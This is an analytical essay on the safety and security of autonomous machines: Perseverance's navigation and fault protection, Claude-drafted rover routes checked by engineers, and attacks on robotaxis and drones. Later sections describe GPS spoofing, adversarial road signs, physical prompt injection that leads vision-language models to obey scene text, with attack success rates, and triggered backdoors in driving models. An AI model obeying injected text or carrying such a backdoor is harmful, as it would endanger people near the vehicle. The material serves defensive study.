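Perseverance's driving record alone is weak evidence that it is safe. By the formula for driverless miles, 45 kilometres without a mission-ending accident shows with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is no worse than one such accident per 15 kilometres. The engineers needed confidence before the first kilometre, so they relied on conservative design. In *Fast Approximate Clearance Evaluation for Rovers with Articulated Suspension Systems*, Otsu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) tolerate ACE sometimes rejecting a safe path, but not approving an unsafe one.

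ACE's worst-case limits always held in simulation, where the software had a perfect map. On the test rover Athena, which used real cameras, some part of the rover's measured position fell outside the limits in 1.26 per cent of samples over 130 metres. The worst error in clearance was 12 millimetres. Allowing for an extra 15 millimetres of error in the ground's height removed all the violations. The guarantee therefore depends on how accurately the cameras measure the ground, and 130 metres is a short distance for deciding how large that allowance should be.

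A second test rover, Scarecrow, has the same type of suspension as Perseverance but about a third of its mass, so it presses on the ground about as hard as Perseverance does in Martian gravity. JPL drove it for 42 days over slopes and dense rocks. Otsu and colleagues call the results largely qualitative, because rain, wind and other teams kept altering the test yard and the software was also changing. Much other testing of autonomous machines is probably largely qualitative as well.

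JPL also introduces new abilities in stages. One such ability, Global Localization, corrects Perseverance's estimate of its own position by matching the rover's pictures to an orbital map. Without correction, the estimate gets worse as the rover drives, and AutoNav compensates by widening the forbidden zones until no path is left. In July 2023, engineers showed that they could run the new software separately from the code it shared a processor with. In September, they ran it on Mars with old pictures and compared its answers with the expected ones. Only the third stage would let it change the rover's position estimate.

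Tests on Earth found two bugs before that stage began. One was in a command that was meant to check whether files had arrived intact but always altered the stored value it was supposed to check. JPL's full engineering copy of the rover had been unavailable during early development, which may be why the bugs weren't found sooner. By October 2026, Perseverance could check its position against orbital maps during a drive, according to Engadget's *NASA's Perseverance rover breaks record for off-world driving distance*. This pace of development would be too slow for a developer that wants to update a combat aircraft overnight.

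### Fault protection and the value of stopping

*Fault protection* is spacecraft software that detects problems and limits the damage. Perseverance's software checks the rover's measured tilt eight times a second and stops the drive if the tilt exceeds a limit, regardless of what AutoNav predicted. The measurement comes from accelerometers, so errors in the camera map do not affect it. For more serious faults, spacecraft have a *safe mode*, in which they stop all activity not needed for survival, keep themselves powered and warm, and wait for instructions from Earth.

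Stopping gives engineers time to find a cause. In 2023 and early 2024, Perseverance's steering motors stalled several times, at least twice because wheels were pushing against mostly buried rocks. Some of the stalls made a brake close while its motor was still turning too fast. Each motor is allowed only five such events in its lifetime, and one had three within 156 sols. JPL halted all driving, and engineers found that pairs of brakes shared a control channel, so a stalled motor's brake could not close until the other motor had stopped. They changed nine software settings and resumed driving 14 sols after the last event.

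An aircraft with the same kind of problem could not stop in mid-air while its makers investigated. The backup manoeuvre in the X-62A tests was a level turn, which needs a working engine and controls. A lander has even fewer options. If it cut its engines 100 metres above Mars, where gravity is about 3.7 metres per second squared, it would hit the ground about 7 seconds later at about 27 metres per second. Landing systems therefore have to be fail-operational. Perseverance's co-processor also helped to guide its landing. If the co-processor fails now, the main computer can take over and the rover will only drive more slowly, but a descending lander has no time for a slower method.

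Even on Mars, stopping too readily is a problem because it slows the rover down. In March 2024, Perseverance entered terrain where AutoNav repeatedly found no acceptable path. For two months, people planned each drive only as far as they could see safe ground. The rover averaged 43 metres per drive, compared with 130 metres for its AutoNav drives.

JPL engineers responded by reducing the required belly clearance from 25 to 20 centimetres and raising the greatest tilt AutoNav could plan for from 16 degrees to 20. In August, the rover's first two drives up a steep slope stopped short, mainly because of the tilt. Engineers then ran thousands of simulated drives and raised the planning limit again, to 24 degrees. Verma and colleagues say that the changes did not increase the risk to the rover, because fault protection would still stop it at 25 degrees. But the gap between the two limits had shrunk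 from 9 degrees to 1, so the rover now relies more on the simulations and on fault protection. AutoNav stopped running out of paths, but four of the next five drives in one stretch still ended early because the wheels were slipping too much on loose, sandy slopes.

### Waypoints from a language model

AutoNav plans the rover's path over nearby ground, but people have traditionally chosen the waypoints. For drives on 8 and 10 December 2025, JPL had Anthropic's Claude, a model that can interpret images as well as text, choose them instead. The model ran on Earth. According to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), it analysed orbital pictures and slope data, identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a continuous path with waypoints.

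According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, engineers first gave Claude data and experience from years of rover driving. Claude then built the route from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its own waypoints, and wrote the commands in the specialised Rover Markup Language.

JPL then ran the commands through a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables. The simulation tested whether the commands were compatible with the flight software and predicted the rover's positions and any hazards on the way. Engineers also reviewed the route and made what Anthropic calls minor changes. Where the path ran through a narrow corridor between sand ripples, ground-level pictures that Claude had not seen showed the ripples more clearly, and the rover drivers split the route into shorter segments.

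That correction may have been more important than it sounds, because AutoNav detects rocks and steep slopes well but does not detect sand by itself. NASA explains that planners therefore have to mark sandy areas as keep-out zones. Spirit got permanently stuck in sand in 2009. If Claude had routed Perseverance into deep sand, the on-board path check could have approved every metre, leaving the slip limit to stop the rover after its wheels had begun to slip. The simulation would have helped only if it represented the sand correctly.

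Perseverance drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second. Two successful drives are weak evidence of reliability, and they tested the corrected route rather than Claude's original. Even two independent successes with unedited plans would rule out only failure rates above 78 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Anthropic says the engineers estimate that Claude will halve their route-planning time, but it gives no timings and has an obvious interest in the result. The drives do show that a language model can draft a usable route when people and conventional software check it before it reaches the rover.

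### Moving more decisions on board

JPL would like to go further, and Matt Wallace, who manages its Exploration Systems Office, imagines intelligent systems running aboard rovers, helicopters and drones. Perseverance could not run a model like Claude, because its fastest processor is a 2-gigahertz chip. JPL installed the chip to communicate with the Ingenuity helicopter and now also uses it for Global Localization.

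The rover has nevertheless taken over one planning job from people on Earth. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) describes software that schedules activities on the spot to waste less time and energy. NASA delivered it in late 2023, and it has raised the rover's scientific productivity by more than 10 per cent, according to Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026). Both articles call the software AI, but a scheduler can work entirely by rules that people wrote.

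Abcouwer and colleagues tested a way to add a learned model to the driving software without relying on it for safety. They trained the model on simulated terrain to predict where ACE would block the rover, and used its predictions to rank candidate paths. The simulated rover still took only paths that passed ACE's check. If the model ranked a blocked path first, the software lost some time and tried the next one. In simulation, the new rankings greatly reduced the number of safety checks and kept the rate of successful drives at least as high as before.

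The same arrangement would not protect a rover from a learned planner that misjudged sand, because ACE checks the shape of the ground but not whether it will support a wheel. People on Earth will still have to assess sand ripples until rovers can measure that support themselves.

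## Attacks through sensors, signs and software updates

Robotaxis and military drones work among people, some of whom may look for inputs that make these machines fail. The Perseverance rover can get trapped in sand, but nobody on Mars is trying to mislead it. Tests without an adversary are weak evidence about how a robotaxi or drone would handle a deliberate attack, because they measure how often things go wrong by chance.

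Suppose dirt happens to hide a stop sign from a robotaxi's cameras once in 100 million miles. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, as Waymo's does, would meet such a sign about every six months. If an attacker copies the pattern of dirt onto a sign that 200 robotaxis pass each day, the fleet would meet it 200 times a day. The original rate was accurate, but it no longer applies because the attacker has changed the conditions.

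Attacks also make a backup sensor less useful, because one attacker may be able to deceive it and the main sensor at once, in which case the two failures are not independent. Al-Refai and colleagues surveyed four fields, including one that covers vehicles, robots and drones, and found that all four lacked safety guarantees under adversarial conditions.

### False positions

A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position from faint radio signals. When jamming blocks those signals, the receiver detects the loss. *Spoofing* replaces them with false ones, so the receiver reports a wrong position without any warning.

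In an authorised test in 2012, Todd Humphreys and colleagues at the University of Texas sent false GPS signals to a small uncrewed helicopter. The signals made its computer calculate that it was climbing, so it descended. A human pilot had to take over to keep it from hitting the ground.

The main defence is to compare the satellite position with measurements that do not depend on it. A car can count wheel turns, measure its own acceleration and match nearby buildings to a map. The comparison needs some tolerance because wheels slip. If the wheel-based estimate drifts by 1 per cent of the distance driven, after two kilometres the car cannot distinguish a false shift of 20 metres from its own error. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warns that subtle bias in the inputs can gradually skew this kind of estimate without raising an obvious alarm. A vehicle can remove the accumulated drift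 by matching landmarks to a map, as the Perseverance rover does with orbital maps, but a drone over open sea has no landmarks to match.

### Altered road signs

Researchers have designed stickers and posters that make image-recognition networks miss a real road sign or detect one that isn't there. Most experiments have used academic networks, but *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful attack on a commercial car's recognition system.

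*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest test of traffic-sign attacks on production cars. The researchers tested four popular car models from 2023 and 2024 against three published methods of hiding stop signs and 25 mph signs. Of 30 combinations of method, sign and car, 28 never worked. The other two hid a stop sign from one model in all three attempts. The overall success rate was about 7 per cent, compared with an average of 52 per cent when the methods' inventors tested them on networks other than the ones they were designed for.

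The team tried each combination only three times. A method that works half the time would fail all three attempts in one case out of eight, so some of the 28 may work occasionally. The team also drove at only 5 mph, in bright sunshine.

Wang and colleagues suspect that memory protects many cars. Three of the four models remembered a sign for at least a minute after the team had removed it, and forgot it only on passing its position. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack must work every time the car might detect it, whereas a fake sign has to work only once. If an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each of *n* independent occasions,

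$$P(\text{real sign hidden}) = p^n, \qquad P(\text{fake sign accepted}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If a car has ten chances to detect a sign, a sticker that works 90 per cent of the time hides the sign on all ten in only 35 per cent of approaches. A poor forgery that works 10 per cent of the time is accepted at least once in 65 per cent. These figures treat the chances as independent, but successive camera images resemble one another, so the real difference is probably smaller. Memory does not explain all the results of these tests, because the car that missed the stop signs had it, while the one car without it resisted all six attacks.

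The cars in the study were driver-assistance models, so a person at the wheel could still see the stop sign. A driverless taxi can use a map of permanent signs, which defeats most attempts to hide or forge one. The map doesn't help with temporary signs at roadworks, so the taxi has to act on some signs without checking them against the map.

### When a vehicle obeys a sign it should only read

A vision-language model can read whole sentences in a camera image and may treat them as instructions from the person in charge, a weakness that older recognition systems lack. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*, and it was already a familiar problem for software agents that read web pages and emails.

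Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested it on two general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller, openly available InternVL2.5 8B. They gave the models four jobs:

- choosing which of two roofs a drone should land on in an emergency, in simulation
- choosing a car's next action from six camera views of real streets
- finding a particular police car from a simulated drone
- deciding whether a small physical robot car should stop for an obstacle

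The team searched for misleading signs that would work across many views of a scene. For the first three jobs, it tested the signs by inserting them digitally into pictures it had not used when designing them. It printed the signs for the robot car. The table gives the share of cases in which the model chose what the attacker wanted.

| Job | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
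|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Driving | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Finding a police car | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | 4% | 88% | 17% | 54% |
| Robot car, sign beside the route | 4% | 93% | 17% | 42% |

GPT-4o performed better than InternVL when there was no sign, but it was more easily misled by signs, probably because it reads text better. InternVL's driving result is less clear because it chose the attacker's preferred action a third of the time even without a sign, and the margins of error were about 15 percentage points.

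Burbano and colleagues also ran the landing task as a continuous simulated flight. The drone always chose the clear roof when there was no sign, but went to a debris-covered roof in 92 per cent of runs when there was one.

GPT-4o's explanations suggest that the signs misled it even though it perceived the scene correctly. In the robot-car test, it described the obstacle and noted that moving forward could cause a collision, but then cited the sign as a reason to think that moving forward was safe. A sharper camera would not have corrected that mistake and might have made the sign easier to read. Signs in Chinese and Spanish also worked, so a filter that looked only for English commands would miss them.

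The robot-car figures count the commands the model gave when shown photographs from the robot's camera, not collisions. The experiment assumed that the attacker knew the operator's instructions to the model and could test signs on the same model beforehand. Testing beforehand may not be necessary, since *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports high success in simulated and real settings without any queries to the target system.

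Neither team attacked a production vehicle. A conventional driving system has no component that could take a sentence as an order, so the result matters more for cars with vision-language-action models, such as XPeng's. These models learn from driving data, in which people ignore most roadside text. That might make them harder to mislead than GPT-4o, but it might also teach them to follow a handwritten detour sign. Robustness to physical attacks "remains unclear" for driving systems of this kind, according to *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026).

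### Why the car can't just ignore text

Burbano and colleagues proposed defences but did not test any. The obvious defence, discarding all text in the scene, would stop a car from obeying a forged "turn right" but also a real "road closed". Experiments in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) showed this drawback by mixing misleading text with useful notices.

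Most of the measurements come from image-editing software, where a useful notice might be a copyright warning. Unprotected GPT-4o followed 8 per cent of the misleading texts and 56 per cent of the useful notices. A filter that removed all embedded text reduced both figures to zero. GPT-5, a newer model, produced similar results without protection, following none of the misleading texts and only 4 per cent of the useful notices.

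Chang and colleagues got better results by splitting the work into three calls to the model. The first lists all the text in the scene, the second judges whether each item is a legitimate warning or an attempt to change the task, and the third makes the plan. GPT-4o then followed 1 per cent of the misleading texts and 99 per cent of the useful ones. But the second call also has to read the hostile text, and it performed less well when that text claimed the original task was already complete.

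The evidence for vehicles is much thinner. The three-step check handled a misleading billboard, a road-closed sign and a forged notice on a roof, but each was a single demonstration. The check is also slow. If each step took 99 milliseconds, the time NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 needs for one pass, all three would take about 0.3 seconds, during which a car on a motorway would travel 9 metres. Chang and colleagues suggest training smaller models to do the first two steps.

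### Captured machines and corrupted updates

An attacker who has the machine can study it at length. In December 2011, Iran displayed an American RQ-170 reconnaissance drone it had captured largely intact. An Iranian engineer claimed false navigation signals had made it land, while American officials blamed a malfunction. Iran later exhibited aircraft it described as copies.

A captured drone with a learned model on board would also reveal the model's parameters. When Chang and colleagues knew a model's parameters, they could make nearly invisible changes to a picture that caused the model to produce the attacker's plan in up to 94 per cent of cases. The same kind of changes worked at most 14 per cent of the time on a second model and about 1 per cent on GPT-4o. The team considers such changes less practical in a physical scene than in a digital picture. Still, nobody can claim that a model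 is hard to attack because its parameters are secret once somebody has stolen a car or recovered a drone that carries it.

The Canadian Centre recommends encrypting each model with a key tied to one device, so that a copy will not run on another device, and being able to wipe a lost device remotely. A drone that has lost its radio link cannot receive the wipe command. Its designers could make it erase its memory automatically, but that would also destroy the records investigators need after a mistaken attack.

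An attacker can reach far more machines by corrupting their software than by stealing them. In 2015, the researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep over its mobile connection, partly by replacing the software on one of its chips. Fiat Chrysler then recalled 1.4 million vehicles. The usual protection is a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, which the vehicle checks before it loads the software. The Canadian Centre wants the same check for models and configuration files.

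A signature proves who released an update but doesn't prove that the update is harmless. In 2020, investigators found that intruders had inserted a back door into Orion, a network-management program from SolarWinds, before the company signed it. Thousands of customers then installed the program as genuine. No comparable attack on a robotaxi fleet appears to be public.

Huq and Reyes recommend releasing updates in batches so that a bad one is noticed before it reaches every device. This catches crude sabotage but could miss a back door. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) considers driving models that behave normally until a trigger, such as particular graffiti, appears. If no car in the early batches encounters the trigger, the manufacturer won't notice the back door, however many cars those batches include. The manufacturer therefore also has to control who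 can alter the training data and the unsigned model.

### Limits that still hold after an attack succeeds

Since no filter or signature catches everything, some protection has to work even when an attacker controls the main computer. Huq and Reyes suggest fixed limits in the low-level software that drives the motors, brakes and steering. For example, limiting a car's sideways acceleration to 3 metres per second squared would stop it from swerving hard enough to roll over, but it could still enter the next lane, 3.5 metres away, in about 1.5 seconds. A much tighter limit would prevent that, but it would also prevent an emergency swerve around a child.

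A fallback that does not depend on the AI can give more protection. In the robot-car experiment, a distance sensor wired to the brakes could have stopped the car regardless of the model's output. A laser scan could have ruled out the roof with debris on it. But the drone that followed the wrong car was flying safely, so no physical limit or emergency brake would have stopped it.

The fallback must not use the same camera or update channel as the AI, because one attack can then disable both. The Canadian Centre advises operators to test their safeguards with spoofed sensor data and deceptive inputs. Such tests would reveal a shared camera, but probably not a shared update channel.

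### What ISO/SAE 21434 and the UN regulations require

UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity a condition of type approval. The manufacturer must have a certified cybersecurity management system and show that each vehicle type is protected, according to *UN R155 compliance*, a guide by VicOne, which sells car security products. The Italian Type Approval Authority (2022) audits the management system separately from assessing and testing the vehicle. The regulation has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 2026.

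Manufacturers widely use the engineering standard ISO/SAE 21434 to meet it. The standard calls for a threat analysis, followed by security work that continues until the manufacturer stops supporting the vehicle. For false navigation signals, engineers would identify the car's estimate of its position as what needs protecting and work out the harm a wrong estimate could cause. They would then list the ways an attacker could corrupt the estimate and rate how feasible each one is, given the time, skill and equipment it takes. Finally, they would decide whether to remove, reduce, share or accept the risk.

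This works well for a missing signature check, which an engineer can find and repair. A model's tendency to obey signs is harder to repair because it is spread across billions of parameters. Retraining may weaken the tendency without eliminating it, and testers cannot try every possible sign. The feasibility rating can go out of date quickly, because an attack that took experts months to develop may later need only a printer. A 2024 supplement to Regulation 155 improved its explanations and examples of spoofing, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2021), but neither the regulation nor the standard specifies how often a misleading sign may fool a car.

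UN Regulation 156 covers software updates, including those that a mechanic installs by cable. According to the software company itemis, the manufacturer must assess whether each update affects the existing approval. An identification number records which approved software a vehicle has and, according to the testing company UL, can be used to determine the vehicle's current configuration.

The number identifies a retrained model but cannot show how the model's behaviour has changed, for example that the car now drives off too early after stopping for a school bus.

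Both regulations cover only road vehicles, not military drones or rovers, and apply only in countries that have adopted them. The United States has not adopted them, so Waymo does not need these approvals there.

### Where safety and security conflict

A car whose sensors disagree has a good safety reason to stop. But anyone who can make the sensors disagree can then stop the car. How easy this is depends on the design:

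| Design | Sensors an attacker must deceive to stop the car | Sensors an attacker must deceive to mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 | 1 |
| Two sensors, stop if they disagree | 1 | 2 |
| Three sensors, follow the majority, stop if all disagree | 2 | 2 |

Adding a second sensor makes the car harder to mislead, but an attacker can still stop it as easily as before. Majority voting among three sensors should make stopping it harder, provided that the sensors are of different kinds, since one forged sign can deceive three cameras. But if only the lidar detects a pedestrian at night, a car that follows the majority will hit her. Safety engineers would therefore have the car brake when any sensor reports a person, which lets an attacker stop it by deceiving just one.

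Braking is still the right choice, because a needless stop is usually far less harmful than hitting someone. The car can make the attack less rewarding by slowing down before it stops. A car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 19 metres to stop from 15 metres per second, but only about 5 metres from 8 metres per second. The lower speed gives it time to collect more evidence while it can still avoid any real obstacle. If the doubt remains, it should try to leave the traffic lane. Otherwise, an attacker could choose a time to stop many cars at a busy junction and block a city much as the accidental failures in San Francisco and Wuhan did.

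An attacker can do harm just by slowing an AI's decisions. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) concerns text in a scene that makes a robot's model reason for too long. A timer limits the danger by handing control to a simple fallback whenever the model is late, but triggering that fallback gives the attacker another way to stop the machine.

Software updates create a similar conflict. Once criminals know of a security hole, every day of delay leaves the fleet exposed, but a rushed repair can introduce a new fault, as Waymo's August 2025 release did. Approval also takes time. Zastrow (2021), in slides for the carmaker Stellantis, explained that an update affecting a registered car's approval requires an extension of that approval or a new one, and listed differences between national laws on such updates as an unsolved problem. If authorities treat every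 retrained model as a new version, a manufacturer may have to choose between leaving a known weakness in place and taking its cars off the road.

As a middle course, the manufacturer could immediately restrict what the cars do, for example by keeping them away from roadworks while engineers retrain a model that obeys forged detour signs. A restriction is much easier to assess than a new model, and authorities could approve a set of restrictions in advance. They would still have to check that each one is safe, because a command for all the cars to stop at once, wherever they are, would be dangerous.

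Safety engineers want to be able to return to the previous software version if an update goes wrong, but security engineers want to block old versions because an attacker could reinstall one to exploit a flaw that the manufacturer has since fixed. A car could accept only the older versions that the manufacturer still lists as secure. After an urgent security repair, the list may contain no older versions. If the repair is faulty, the car will then have to rely on its fallback until engineers produce a new repair.
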